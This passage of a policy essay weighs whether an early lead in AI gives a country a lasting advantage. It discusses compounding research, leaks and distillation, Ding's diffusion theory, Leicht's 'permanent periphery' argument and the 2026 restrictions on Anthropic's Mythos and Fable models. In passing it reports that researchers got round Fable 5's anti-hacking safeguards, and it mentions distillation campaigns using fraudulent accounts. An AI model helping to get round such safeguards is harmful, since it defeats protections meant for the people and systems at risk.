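Davidson objected for a different reason. He thinks most technology spreads because companies sell products and publish results, and that spies and hackers account for only a small part. A rival with good AI of its own could also take products apart much faster than humans can. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up almost as much as invention if both countries had equally good AI, but said he was imagining one country well ahead. Davidson then estimated that in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in the AI 2027 scenario, a six-month lead might mean roughly a millionfold difference in effective compute, perhaps equivalent to a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. He conceded that copying could well be too slow with a gap that large. By the end, the two disagreed less about secrecy than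 about how fast AI would improve and how soon factories would follow.

### From better models to chips and weapons

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claims for the third premise. In Situational Awareness, he imagines a billion or more automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, a change comparable to an army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years. Robots would build more robot factories, giving the leading country more weapons as well as better ones. He thinks even nuclear deterrence could fail, because better sensors might find submarines and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch.

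Anthropic is more restrained, but it expects AI to shorten research and development in chips, biotechnology and materials. It also says that a government could deploy a new capability in hacking, targeting or drone coordination within weeks of a model acquiring it. This is easy to believe for hacking, because the model finds the flaw and writes the code, and nobody has to build anything physical.

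Chips are the most important case for the compounding argument because better chips help produce better AI, unlike a new cancer drug. But fast progress is also hardest to believe in chipmaking. Anthropic itself says that China has spent enormous sums on its chip industry since well before the export controls, and still cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity because it lacks the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If years of money and talented engineers could not speed this up, an abundance of AI engineers may not speed it up much either. This weakens the claim that a lead in models soon becomes a lead in chips, but it also suggests that the American lead in chips could last for quite a while without help from AI.

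### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is the fullest recent statement by a frontier AI company of the view that an early lead compounds. It divides the contest between the United States and China into four fronts: intelligence (having the most capable models), domestic adoption (using them throughout business and government), global distribution (supplying the chips and models that other countries run on), and resilience (keeping a country politically stable while AI changes its economy). Anthropic ranks intelligence first, but it thinks China could make up for having weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling cheap AI abroad.

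In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. The United States and its allies use the time to strengthen their cyber defences and write the rules for AI. Their lead attracts more allies and more of the world's best scientists, which widens the lead further. The United States also gains leverage to make China cooperate on AI governance and trade.

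In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted them across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has adopted its own. Chinese hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most of the world. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many poorer countries, using older Chinese chips that China can spare because its own companies have American chips.

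Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy to reach the first scenario. It wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres, and sales of chipmaking equipment that get past existing rules. It also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and American developers to share information about them with one another and the government. Finally, it wants the government to promote American AI abroad. The government has since addressed remote access in its November 2026 rule, but it has also allowed large chip sales to China.

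Anthropic sells frontier models, and all of these policies would help its business by holding back Chinese competitors, protecting its models from imitators and finding it customers. That is a reason to check its claims against other sources, though it doesn't make them false. The company also makes a non-commercial argument that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

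A bigger weakness is the choice of scenarios. Anthropic describes one in which the United States adopts the policies and gets a large lead, and another in which it doesn't and the lead disappears. It leaves out two that a sceptic would want to see, one in which the United States adopts the policies and China keeps up anyway, and one in which the United States is two years ahead but gains little from it.

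Two of the proposals are also in tension. American developers pay for chips partly by selling access to their models, but distillation depends on that same access, so developers that sell more widely have more accounts to monitor.

Anthropic expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" that neither side wins for good. So the lead it wants to "lock in" would have to be continually maintained, and is much weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

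### Which premises a lasting advantage needs

A country can do a lot with a lead that never grows, though a lasting advantage requires much more. If a Chinese company had built Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, China could have spent months using it to break into American networks, even if an American company had matched it by the end of the year.

| Premise | For a temporary advantage | For a lasting advantage |
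|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Not needed | Not strictly needed; makes each month of lag worth more |
| Compute buys better models and algorithms | Not needed | Needed, unless something else slows the follower |
| A model lead carries over to other fields | Needed in at least one field | Needed in many fields |
| The leader can prevent copying | Needed for a few months | Needed for as long as the advantage is to last |

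A lead could last even if AI doesn't speed up AI research, the premise that gets the most attention. Sytsma finds that a lead can still compound through a loop of wide use and reinvested income. The fourth premise doesn't have to hold perfectly, since some leakage is harmless. But year after year, copying must help the follower less than its shortage of chips and money hurts it.

The argument also requires that AI progress not slow down, a condition none of the premises covers. If progress slows, followers close the gap even without leaks. Mateusz points out that nobody knows what limits self-improving AI would run into. Davidson made a similar point to Kokotajlo, saying that once an intelligence explosion slows down, a country like Germany will have access to AI about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo answered that the leader might by then own more than half of the world's useful productive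 capacity. But he accepted that the leader would have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory on Earth or a head start in space, because otherwise the rest of the world would eventually catch up.

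## The case that leads in AI are short-lived

Kokotajlo and Davidson discuss a country that has already pulled far ahead. Other writers doubt that any country will get that far ahead. Some think rivals will soon learn whatever the leader knows. Others think a country becomes powerful by using a technology throughout its economy, which takes decades, so having the best version a few months earlier hardly matters.

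### How knowledge gets out

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge leaks. They begin with the word "race", which the White House put in the title of its AI plan in July 2025. In the plan, the White House compares the contest to the space race, which ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson see no such finish line in AI. To win for good, they argue, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and watch it from then on, or threaten it with annihilation. They suspect that officials who talk about winning have not thought this far ahead.

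A race without a finish line can still have a lasting leader, so Arbel and Tokson rely on leaks to argue that leads are short. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Earlier language models began writing their answers immediately, whereas o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, worked through a problem at length first and so could use more computation on it. Researchers had long speculated that this would produce new abilities, but outsiders did not know whether it would work at scale.

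OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but the release itself told competitors what they most needed to know. They moved their efforts to an approach that they now knew would work. DeepSeek reproduced key parts of o1 within about two months and released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. (DeepSeek, for its part, had built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models.)

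Copying can be much faster than discovery. Suppose a company has twelve plausible methods, tests one a month, and finds that only the last one works. A rival that learns which method worked can skip the eleven failures. If it needs four months to work out the details, it ends up four months behind, even if the leader had searched for five years.

But a rival that only copies never catches up. At the growth rate Negele and colleagues estimated, a four-month gap amounts to a factor of about 2.4 in effective compute. Arbel and Tokson go further and say that a leader who speeds up may bring competitors closer. That would require rivals to copy faster as the leader discovers faster, and the o1 episode isn't enough to show that they do.

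The episode may also make copying look easier than it was. The idea behind o1 was already in the research literature, so DeepSeek may have been working on it before September 2024. The four-month gap is the time between the two releases, but OpenAI had o1 working for some time before announcing it.

### Whether companies can stop the leaks

Arbel and Tokson describe several other leaks. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, which suggests that it learned from OpenAI's models. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges in distillation campaigns against its models.

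Companies can do something about most of these leaks, though at very different costs.

| How knowledge gets out | Example | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Google's transformer | Keeping results secret |
| Open weights | Meta's Llama | Keeping weights private |
| Distillation | The campaigns against Anthropic | Selling access to fewer customers and monitoring them |
| Staff who change employers | Competitors poaching researchers | Vetting, and limits on changing jobs |
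| Theft | A known breach at a major AI company | Much better security |
| Proof that a method works | OpenAI's o1 | Not releasing the best models |

American companies already keep the weights of their frontier models private, and they no longer publish all their methods, as OpenAI showed with o1. They could also restrict access to their models, which would make the leaks of 2017 to 2025 a poor guide to the future. A company gives up little by keeping its methods secret, but doing so would not have prevented the most important leak in the o1 case. OpenAI could have prevented that leak only by keeping o1's existence secret, and then it could not have earned money from the model.

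In 2026 Anthropic limited who could use Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who has worked with American technology companies in China for 35 years, thinks this achieved little. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he cites reports that unauthorised people got access anyway, and says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was as good at cybersecurity on new benchmarks. One company's restraint therefore does little unless its competitors hold back too. But OpenAI is also American, so the example does not show that China had caught up.

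Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Graylin points out that Chinese developers usually publish detailed papers with each major release. If American companies stopped publishing and Chinese companies did not, American companies could draw on Chinese research as well as their own. Secrecy might lengthen the American lead, at least until Chinese companies stopped publishing too.

Preventing the theft of ideas would not stop Chinese researchers from making the same discoveries themselves. According to Graylin, researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied there. With that much talent, China doesn't need to steal every idea, though Anthropic would answer that the country still needs chips to test them.

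### Customers who can leave, and AI that improves itself

Some technology companies keep their lead because network effects make their products more useful as more people use them. A new social network, for example, has to persuade people to leave one that all their friends are on. Arbel and Tokson find few such effects in AI, where a customer can switch to another model because it is cheaper, faster or more reliable. They quote the title of a memo by a senior Google engineer, "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Graylin reports that Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

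Arbel and Tokson admit that both sides have strong arguments, and that companies may yet find ways to keep their customers. They also note that AI companies change places on the leaderboards every month. This makes it harder for any one company to gain a monopoly, but the United States loses nothing when a customer leaves OpenAI for Google. Low prices matter more for countries, because cheap Chinese models limit what American companies can charge. That weakens the loop Sytsma describes, in which income from AI pays for more chips.

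Arbel and Tokson doubt that even self-improving AI, the hardest case for their argument, would give anyone a durable lead, because diminishing returns are normal in technology. Performance tends to rise by about the same amount each time compute increases tenfold, so each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to set the final limits, and China may have the advantage in some of these. Graylin says China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Arbel and Tokson conclude that China will soon catch up once its models can improve themselves too.

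Diminishing returns alone do not make a lead short-lived. If every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a test score, a country with ten times its rival's compute stays ten points ahead for as long as that ratio holds. To catch up, the rival must add compute faster than the leader, find better algorithms, or wait for the leader to reach a limit.

### Ding's theory that power comes from use

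The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that people who worry about leaks should worry about adoption instead. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, spread through most of the economy, and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whereas an older theory holds that it rises by dominating innovation in a fast-growing new industry. In his view, this takes many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors, so a country needs schools and technical associations that can train those engineers.

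His main case is the decades before the First World War, when the United States overtook Britain. American factories adopted machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that they were interchangeable, and these tools spread from industry to industry. Americans also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. As a result, productivity surged across the American economy. Germany had the top chemists and the leading chemical industry, so on the older theory it should have gained the most, but its productivity did not surge as much.

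Ding makes a similar argument about Britain's earlier rise. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he said that people focus too much on cotton textiles, and that the gradual spread of iron machinery did more to put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands. Mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, helped spread the necessary skills.

The most useful test is Japan, which the older theory wrongly predicted would take the lead from the United States. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

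Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, found Ding's theory persuasive on the whole but raised several objections. David Kang thought Japan had been too small to catch up with America. Ding replied that Japan's economy had reached 71 per cent of the size of America's, so the challenge was real. But with about half as many people, Japan would have needed twice America's income per person to draw level, and its population may explain the outcome just as well as Ding's theory does. Daniel Drezner objected that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He also thought the theory was of little use to politicians, because the shifts in power it describes begin decades before anyone sees them. Ding answered that researchers can look for early signs in patents, and that putting his findings into practice is the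 politicians' job.

If Ding is right, a lead in models matters less than Anthropic thinks, but some leads in AI could still last. The United States stayed ahead for generations after it overtook Britain. A rival can copy a model's weights in an afternoon, but it can't copy a large workforce of trained engineers or the habits of thousands of companies, so a lead in deployment might take decades to build or lose.

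People who accept this theory can still disagree about which country is ahead. Ding thinks the United States is better placed because it has more software engineers across its economy and its companies adopt new technology more readily. In a 2023 article, he argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is worse at spreading inventions than at making them. Graylin also thinks use matters more than invention, but he believes China is doing better at using AI. He says Chinese companies are putting "good enough" AI to work at enormous scale while American companies chase AGI.

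### Why adoption might take decades, and why it might not

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why adoption might be slow. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because an invention has to pass through several slow stages before it has much effect. In an example from Jotwell, a legal review site, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion.

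Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station opened, electricity did little for productivity. Many owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

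Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect caution to slow AI down, particularly where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, partly because losing games did no harm, while self-driving cars, whose mistakes can kill people, took more than two decades to develop.

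If adoption takes that long, a few months' lead in models is easy to lose. Suppose Country A gets a new model six months before Country B, but needs 20 years to spread it through its economy, while B needs 15. B finishes four and a half years before A.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful users, when the most aggressive ones determine the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The group's scenario also depends mainly on use by AI companies, governments and the military. An AI company can use its own new model the day it finishes training, which is all the adoption an intelligence explosion requires.

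This reply is convincing about AI companies but less so about the rest of the economy. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still works in a hospital with the same departments, forms and waiting lists, much like a factory owner who has bought a motor but kept the old layout.

AI might also do the redesign itself. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might become the main force behind its own spread, a question Ding leaves open in his reply. Unlike an electric motor, which could not plan a new factory, an AI agent might connect a hospital's records to a new system, rewrite the hospital's procedures and train its staff.

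In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. They were sceptical, partly because the "single prompt" behind it was many thousands of lines long and Google had not released the code. But they accepted that evidence is mounting that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

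Agents that can do this would remove much of the technical delay in adopting AI, but regulators would still need time to approve a medical device, and armies to decide that they trust a weapon. Graylin cites reports that the US military planned operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old, because certifying a newer model can take more than a year. The military is one of the three users that the AI Futures Project expects to move fast, yet in this case it had not benefited from a lead of several months in models.

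Narayanan and Kapoor's companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. That is a fair reason for people who expect sudden transformation to be less sure. It is also a reason for Narayanan and Kapoor to be less sure of their own forecast that change will take decades.

### When a short lead is enough

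Slow adoption is less reassuring in a contest where only relative strength counts, such as war. People still benefit from medicines and machines that reach their country a year late, but an air force that is a year behind its rival may lose all its planes, even if they are much better than the ones it had before.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hacker can use a new model the day it appears, while the hospital under attack may need months to fix its systems. But they expect any such advantage to be brief, because hostile states can match frontier models "within months". They also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years and became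 mainly a defensive technology. However, a country that used its few months to break into a rival's power grid might still have access after the rival had caught up.

Other military uses may take longer. Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity's effects on armed forces were broad but delayed, and came largely through the wider economy. They think AI could also transform warfare, and that armies with a strong AI industry behind them would gain the most. On that view, the country that adopts AI best across its own economy eventually gets the stronger military, and a lead of a few months in models gives it little military advantage.

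Arbel and Tokson say that a temporary lead brings only "minimal rewards", except when the leader uses it to disable its rival permanently. They object mainly that doing so would be monstrous and could start a nuclear war, but they also doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. They admit that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they worry that nobody knows how to control such a system. So in the case that matters most to Aschenbrenner, they disagree with him more about safety than about how long a lead would last.

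### What this side concedes

Arbel and Tokson think American leadership in AI is worth having, like a lead in any other global industry, but that it does not justify abandoning the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits when the government regulates AI. Graylin, who wants much narrower export controls, concedes that some controls could gain time in a war, for instance to strengthen defences and coordinate with allies.

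Arbel and Tokson's larger concession is that some technological leads last. Their examples are the most advanced chipmaking lithography and stealth aircraft, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. These leads depend on factories, huge investments and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. A rival may therefore know exactly what a lithography machine does and still be unable to build one.

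AI runs on chips made with those machines, so the concession partly applies to AI too. Arbel and Tokson think R1 showed that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. If they are right, progress will depend mainly on ideas, and leads will be short. But if followers need far more chips to keep up, the American lead rests partly on an industry that Arbel and Tokson themselves regard as hard to copy. They say policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead through chip design, advanced lithography, very large data centres and power generation.

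## The case that most countries fall behind together

Most countries have no frontier models of their own. Some writers therefore think the lasting gap will be between countries with frontier AI and countries without it, regardless of whether DeepSeek is four months or twelve behind OpenAI.

*Beware the Permanent Periphery* (Leicht 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from a fear common in San Francisco, that AI will leave most people in a "permanent underclass". He thinks the people who should worry most live in other countries. Americans who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that taxes the companies responsible, but Portuguese workers don't have that option because Portugal has no frontier developer to tax. Leicht counts 193 countries in that position.

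He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers earn most of the money, and that power goes to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. His argument depends on all three assumptions, but much follows if they are true.

### From restricted access to lost leverage

First, Leicht expects American companies to become choosier about their customers. Foreign customers might distil a model or misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power to serve everyone. Each of these worries is a reason to serve trusted buyers first, and for an American company under an American government, most of those buyers will probably be American.

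Late access only matters if slightly older models are much less useful. A town hall that drafts letters with AI would probably lose little by using one. But Leicht points to cyber defence, financial trading and large-scale services, where one side's AI competes directly with another's, so a model's usefulness depends on how it compares with the rival's. A bank, for example, has to stop attackers who may be using the latest model. He also doubts that cheap models from fast followers will stay close to the frontier, because training costs keep rising and Chinese companies seem to be losing interest in publishing their weights.

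Leicht suggests that even a permanent two-month delay "could quickly compound". Outside direct contests, this looks too strong. He says people in the American AI industry talk as if 5 per cent annual growth were the minimum. At that rate, a leader two months ahead on the same path is only 0.8 per cent richer than its follower. Even if their economies doubled every year, the leader would be only 12 per cent richer. The gap can become enormous only if the delay itself grows. Leicht thinks it will, but this is the compounding argument again and depends on the same premises about chips and copying.

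The harm from AI also crosses borders more easily than the benefits. A criminal with a good AI model can attack a hospital in a country that has no such model. A furniture maker in Vietnam can lose its customers to a foreign competitor that uses AI to cut costs, even if nobody in Vietnam uses the technology. New products eventually reach other countries, but companies design them for the customers who are first able to use and pay for them.

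Leicht expects the periphery to keep growing and to become healthier and more comfortable, so it would not be poor by today's standards. But exports such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits would buy a shrinking share of the world economy, and governments would be left with little leverage and weak armies by the standards of the day. He compares them to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships until it met steamships.

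The Industrial Revolution is mixed evidence that an early lead lasts, though. Some late starters caught up with Britain or overtook it, while other countries stayed behind for a century or more.

Leicht claims that governments will widen the gap by trying to protect themselves. Suppose a European government orders its ministries to buy a European model. The model is worse than the American ones, so few private companies want it, and the government extends the rule to them. A machine-tool maker that has to use the model now works less efficiently than its foreign competitors and asks for tariffs. Its customers then pay more for machines and ask for protection too. After ten years of this, opening the market would bankrupt half of industry, so no politician dares to do it.

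Leicht knows that protection has sometimes worked. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered young industries and then entered world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they wanted to catch. He doubts that ageing European countries could do the same while the American economy accelerates. He thinks poorer countries are less likely to make this mistake, mainly because they have fewer valuable assets to misuse.

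He advises middle powers to accept dependence and profit from it. He says they should offer American developers land, electricity and money for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models. They should make it easy for workers to change jobs and support them generously during the move, as Denmark does. They should also specialise in things that AI makes more valuable, such as the Netherlands' lithography machines, South Korea's memory chips, German and Japanese manufacturing, or India's drug production. He admits that such positions don't last for ever, but they would earn a country the money to find the next one.

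### Who could use the best models in 2026

Leicht's first premise, restricted access, got its first real test on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

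All eleven named partners are American. Leicht says the first list contained no foreign company or government, though Anthropic did not name the other 40 in its announcement. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of compute, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. These are two of the three pressures Leicht identifies.

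On 2 June, only eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic extended the programme to more than 15 countries, adding about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It also predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months. If so, excluding foreign organisations could have given American ones a head start of a year at most.

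President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to show the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to select those partners. These terms are weaker than Leicht suggests when he describes the order as giving the US government exclusive access for up to 30 days before public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence, and it sets no limits on foreign customers.

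Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could not check its customers' nationality on such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone but left its older models on.

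Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but others can easily test the claim. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

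Americans lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. A software company in Lyon and its competitor in Ohio both went back to an older Claude model, so neither gained on the other. The episode therefore doesn't show how much a country suffers when it lacks the best AI. It does show that the Commerce Department had, or at least claimed, the legal power to withdraw a commercial product worldwide with a single letter, effective the day the letter arrived.

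The treatment of Mythos 5 is better evidence for Leicht's argument, because from 26 June American organisations had access to it while foreign ones waited. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes him calling the directive "simply cartoonish".

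A court may find that the Commerce Department lacks this power. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented because it treats letting someone use a model over the internet as an export. Three of the department's own advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote use, which suggests that it lacked that authority. The directive relied on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have it struck down.

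In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed with the White House on how the voluntary reviews would work, but the administration decided not to publish the agreed framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public does not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. A government in Seoul or Paris therefore can't tell whether it would qualify for early access, or how it could.

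Since October, security professionals anywhere have been able to apply through Anthropic's verification programme for one of three levels of access, which cover its most capable models. Nearly all of the American restrictions so far concern hacking, and the most severe lasted only weeks. For Leicht's prediction to come true, the US government or the companies would have to withhold models that design drugs or run factories, and give up a lot of foreign revenue.

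### China's draft controls

Countries that distrust Washington can turn to Chinese models, but Beijing is preparing limits of its own. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's export control list. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministries allowed a month for comments on the draft but required companies to start registering such exports immediately.

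The draft covers the weights and source code of very large models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that it would restrict core technology for models trained on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the economy if leaked. To be covered, a model must also have at least 2 trillion parameters, like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that using it from abroad over the internet would not.

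The rules would matter most to a country that wanted to run a leading Chinese model in its own data centres. It could still be a customer, but it would need Beijing's permission to have a copy. The draft is much less strict about open-weight models. It exempts anything already public, and China's commerce ministry promises automatic licences for exports involving open-source development, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state-run Global Times. So the draft does not confirm Leicht's suspicion that China is turning away from open models. But it would give officials a list of who exports what, and withdrawing an automatic licence is easier than restricting exports that never needed one.

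### The case for sovereignty

The events of June are the best argument for the policy Leicht warns against. The directive reached San Francisco at 23.21 Paris time on a Friday. French companies that had built their work around Fable 5 lost access to it that night because of a dispute between an American company and American officials, neither of which answers to French voters. A government that did nothing about its dependence after that would be negligent.

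It also weakens Leicht's proposed bargain. A country that hosts an American data centre in return for access owns some land and a power connection, but it still needs Washington's permission to use the model. Leicht thinks the United States would struggle to break such a deal, because it would lose compute that someone had already paid for. Yet the great cost to an American company did not stop the administration in June from shutting down one of the most capable American models for 18 days over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

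A country can also pursue a cheaper form of sovereignty than the one Leicht attacks. It can let its companies buy whichever models they like, while keeping a good open-weight model running on domestic chips for ministries, hospitals and the power grid. That model would be worse than the American ones, but no foreign government could switch it off. Keeping such a backup needn't lead to tariffs, just as keeping a strategic oil reserve doesn't lead a country to ban imported oil. The backup would help least in the contests Leicht worries about most, where a second-best model may lose to the best one every time.

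A real substitute would have to be a frontier model. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. He thinks they could afford it but probably won't do it, because no treasury wants to borrow that much with no obvious way to earn it back. They would also need millions of American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Europe's leading developer, France's Mistral, is not a promising start, since Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* says it has lost a great deal of ground.

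Supporters of such a project often cite Airbus as a precedent. European governments backed it from 1970 against American manufacturers that seemed unbeatable, and it now sells more airliners than Boeing. But it didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and it could take 33 years to catch up because airliners change slowly. Europe could perhaps repeat this if AI stops improving quickly. Otherwise, Leicht is right that the project gets more expensive with every month of delay.

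### What economists expect

Leicht writes mostly about middle powers. Poor countries face a different problem, which Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz set out in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many countries escaped poverty because low wages let them sell their work cheaply. Korinek and Stiglitz warned that AI and other automation could reverse those gains by reducing the need for labour, which these countries have in abundance.

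Suppose, using invented numbers, that answering a customer's call costs $3 in Ohio and $1 in Manila. American companies hire in Manila to save the $2. If AI can answer the call for 20 cents, workers in Manila can keep the contract only by working for less than that. The Philippines gains something too, because its own companies can use the cheap AI. But a country that sells a lot of call-centre work and buys little of it could end up poorer overall.

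Korinek and Stiglitz also expect new technology to reduce demand for some natural resources and to favour a few dominant companies, which tend to be in rich countries. A government can tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but no government can tax Californians for the benefit of people in Manila. A change that makes the world richer overall could therefore leave some countries permanently worse off.

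The IMF's *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models a world economy with several sectors, in which groups of countries differ in how much of their work AI could affect, how prepared they are to use it, and how easily they can get the necessary data and technology. It estimates that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access in the poorer countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

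Part of the reason is what people do for a living. An earlier IMF study, from 2024, estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries. AI can't do much for a farmer who needs a tractor, though that farmer is also less likely to lose work to it.

Even if AI raises output more than twice as much in rich countries as in poor ones, the income gap between them may widen only slightly. If the gains over a decade were 5 per cent in rich countries and 2 per cent in poor ones, both would be better off, and the ratio between their incomes would grow by about 3 per cent. Rich countries' incomes per person are already dozens of times those of the poorest. The IMF's result supports the view that AI will widen the gap between countries, but by far less than Leicht imagines. That is largely because the IMF's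 economists model AI as a boost to productivity, whereas he imagines something closer to a second Industrial Revolution. If expert-level AI arrives soon, their estimate will probably be too low.

The United Nations Development Programme also cites the Industrial Revolution as a warning. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which focuses on Asia and the Pacific, argues that poor countries spent decades catching up with rich ones and that AI could end this. It estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to the region's annual growth, but expects most of the benefit to go to countries that already have reliable electricity, fast internet, skilled workers and capable governments.

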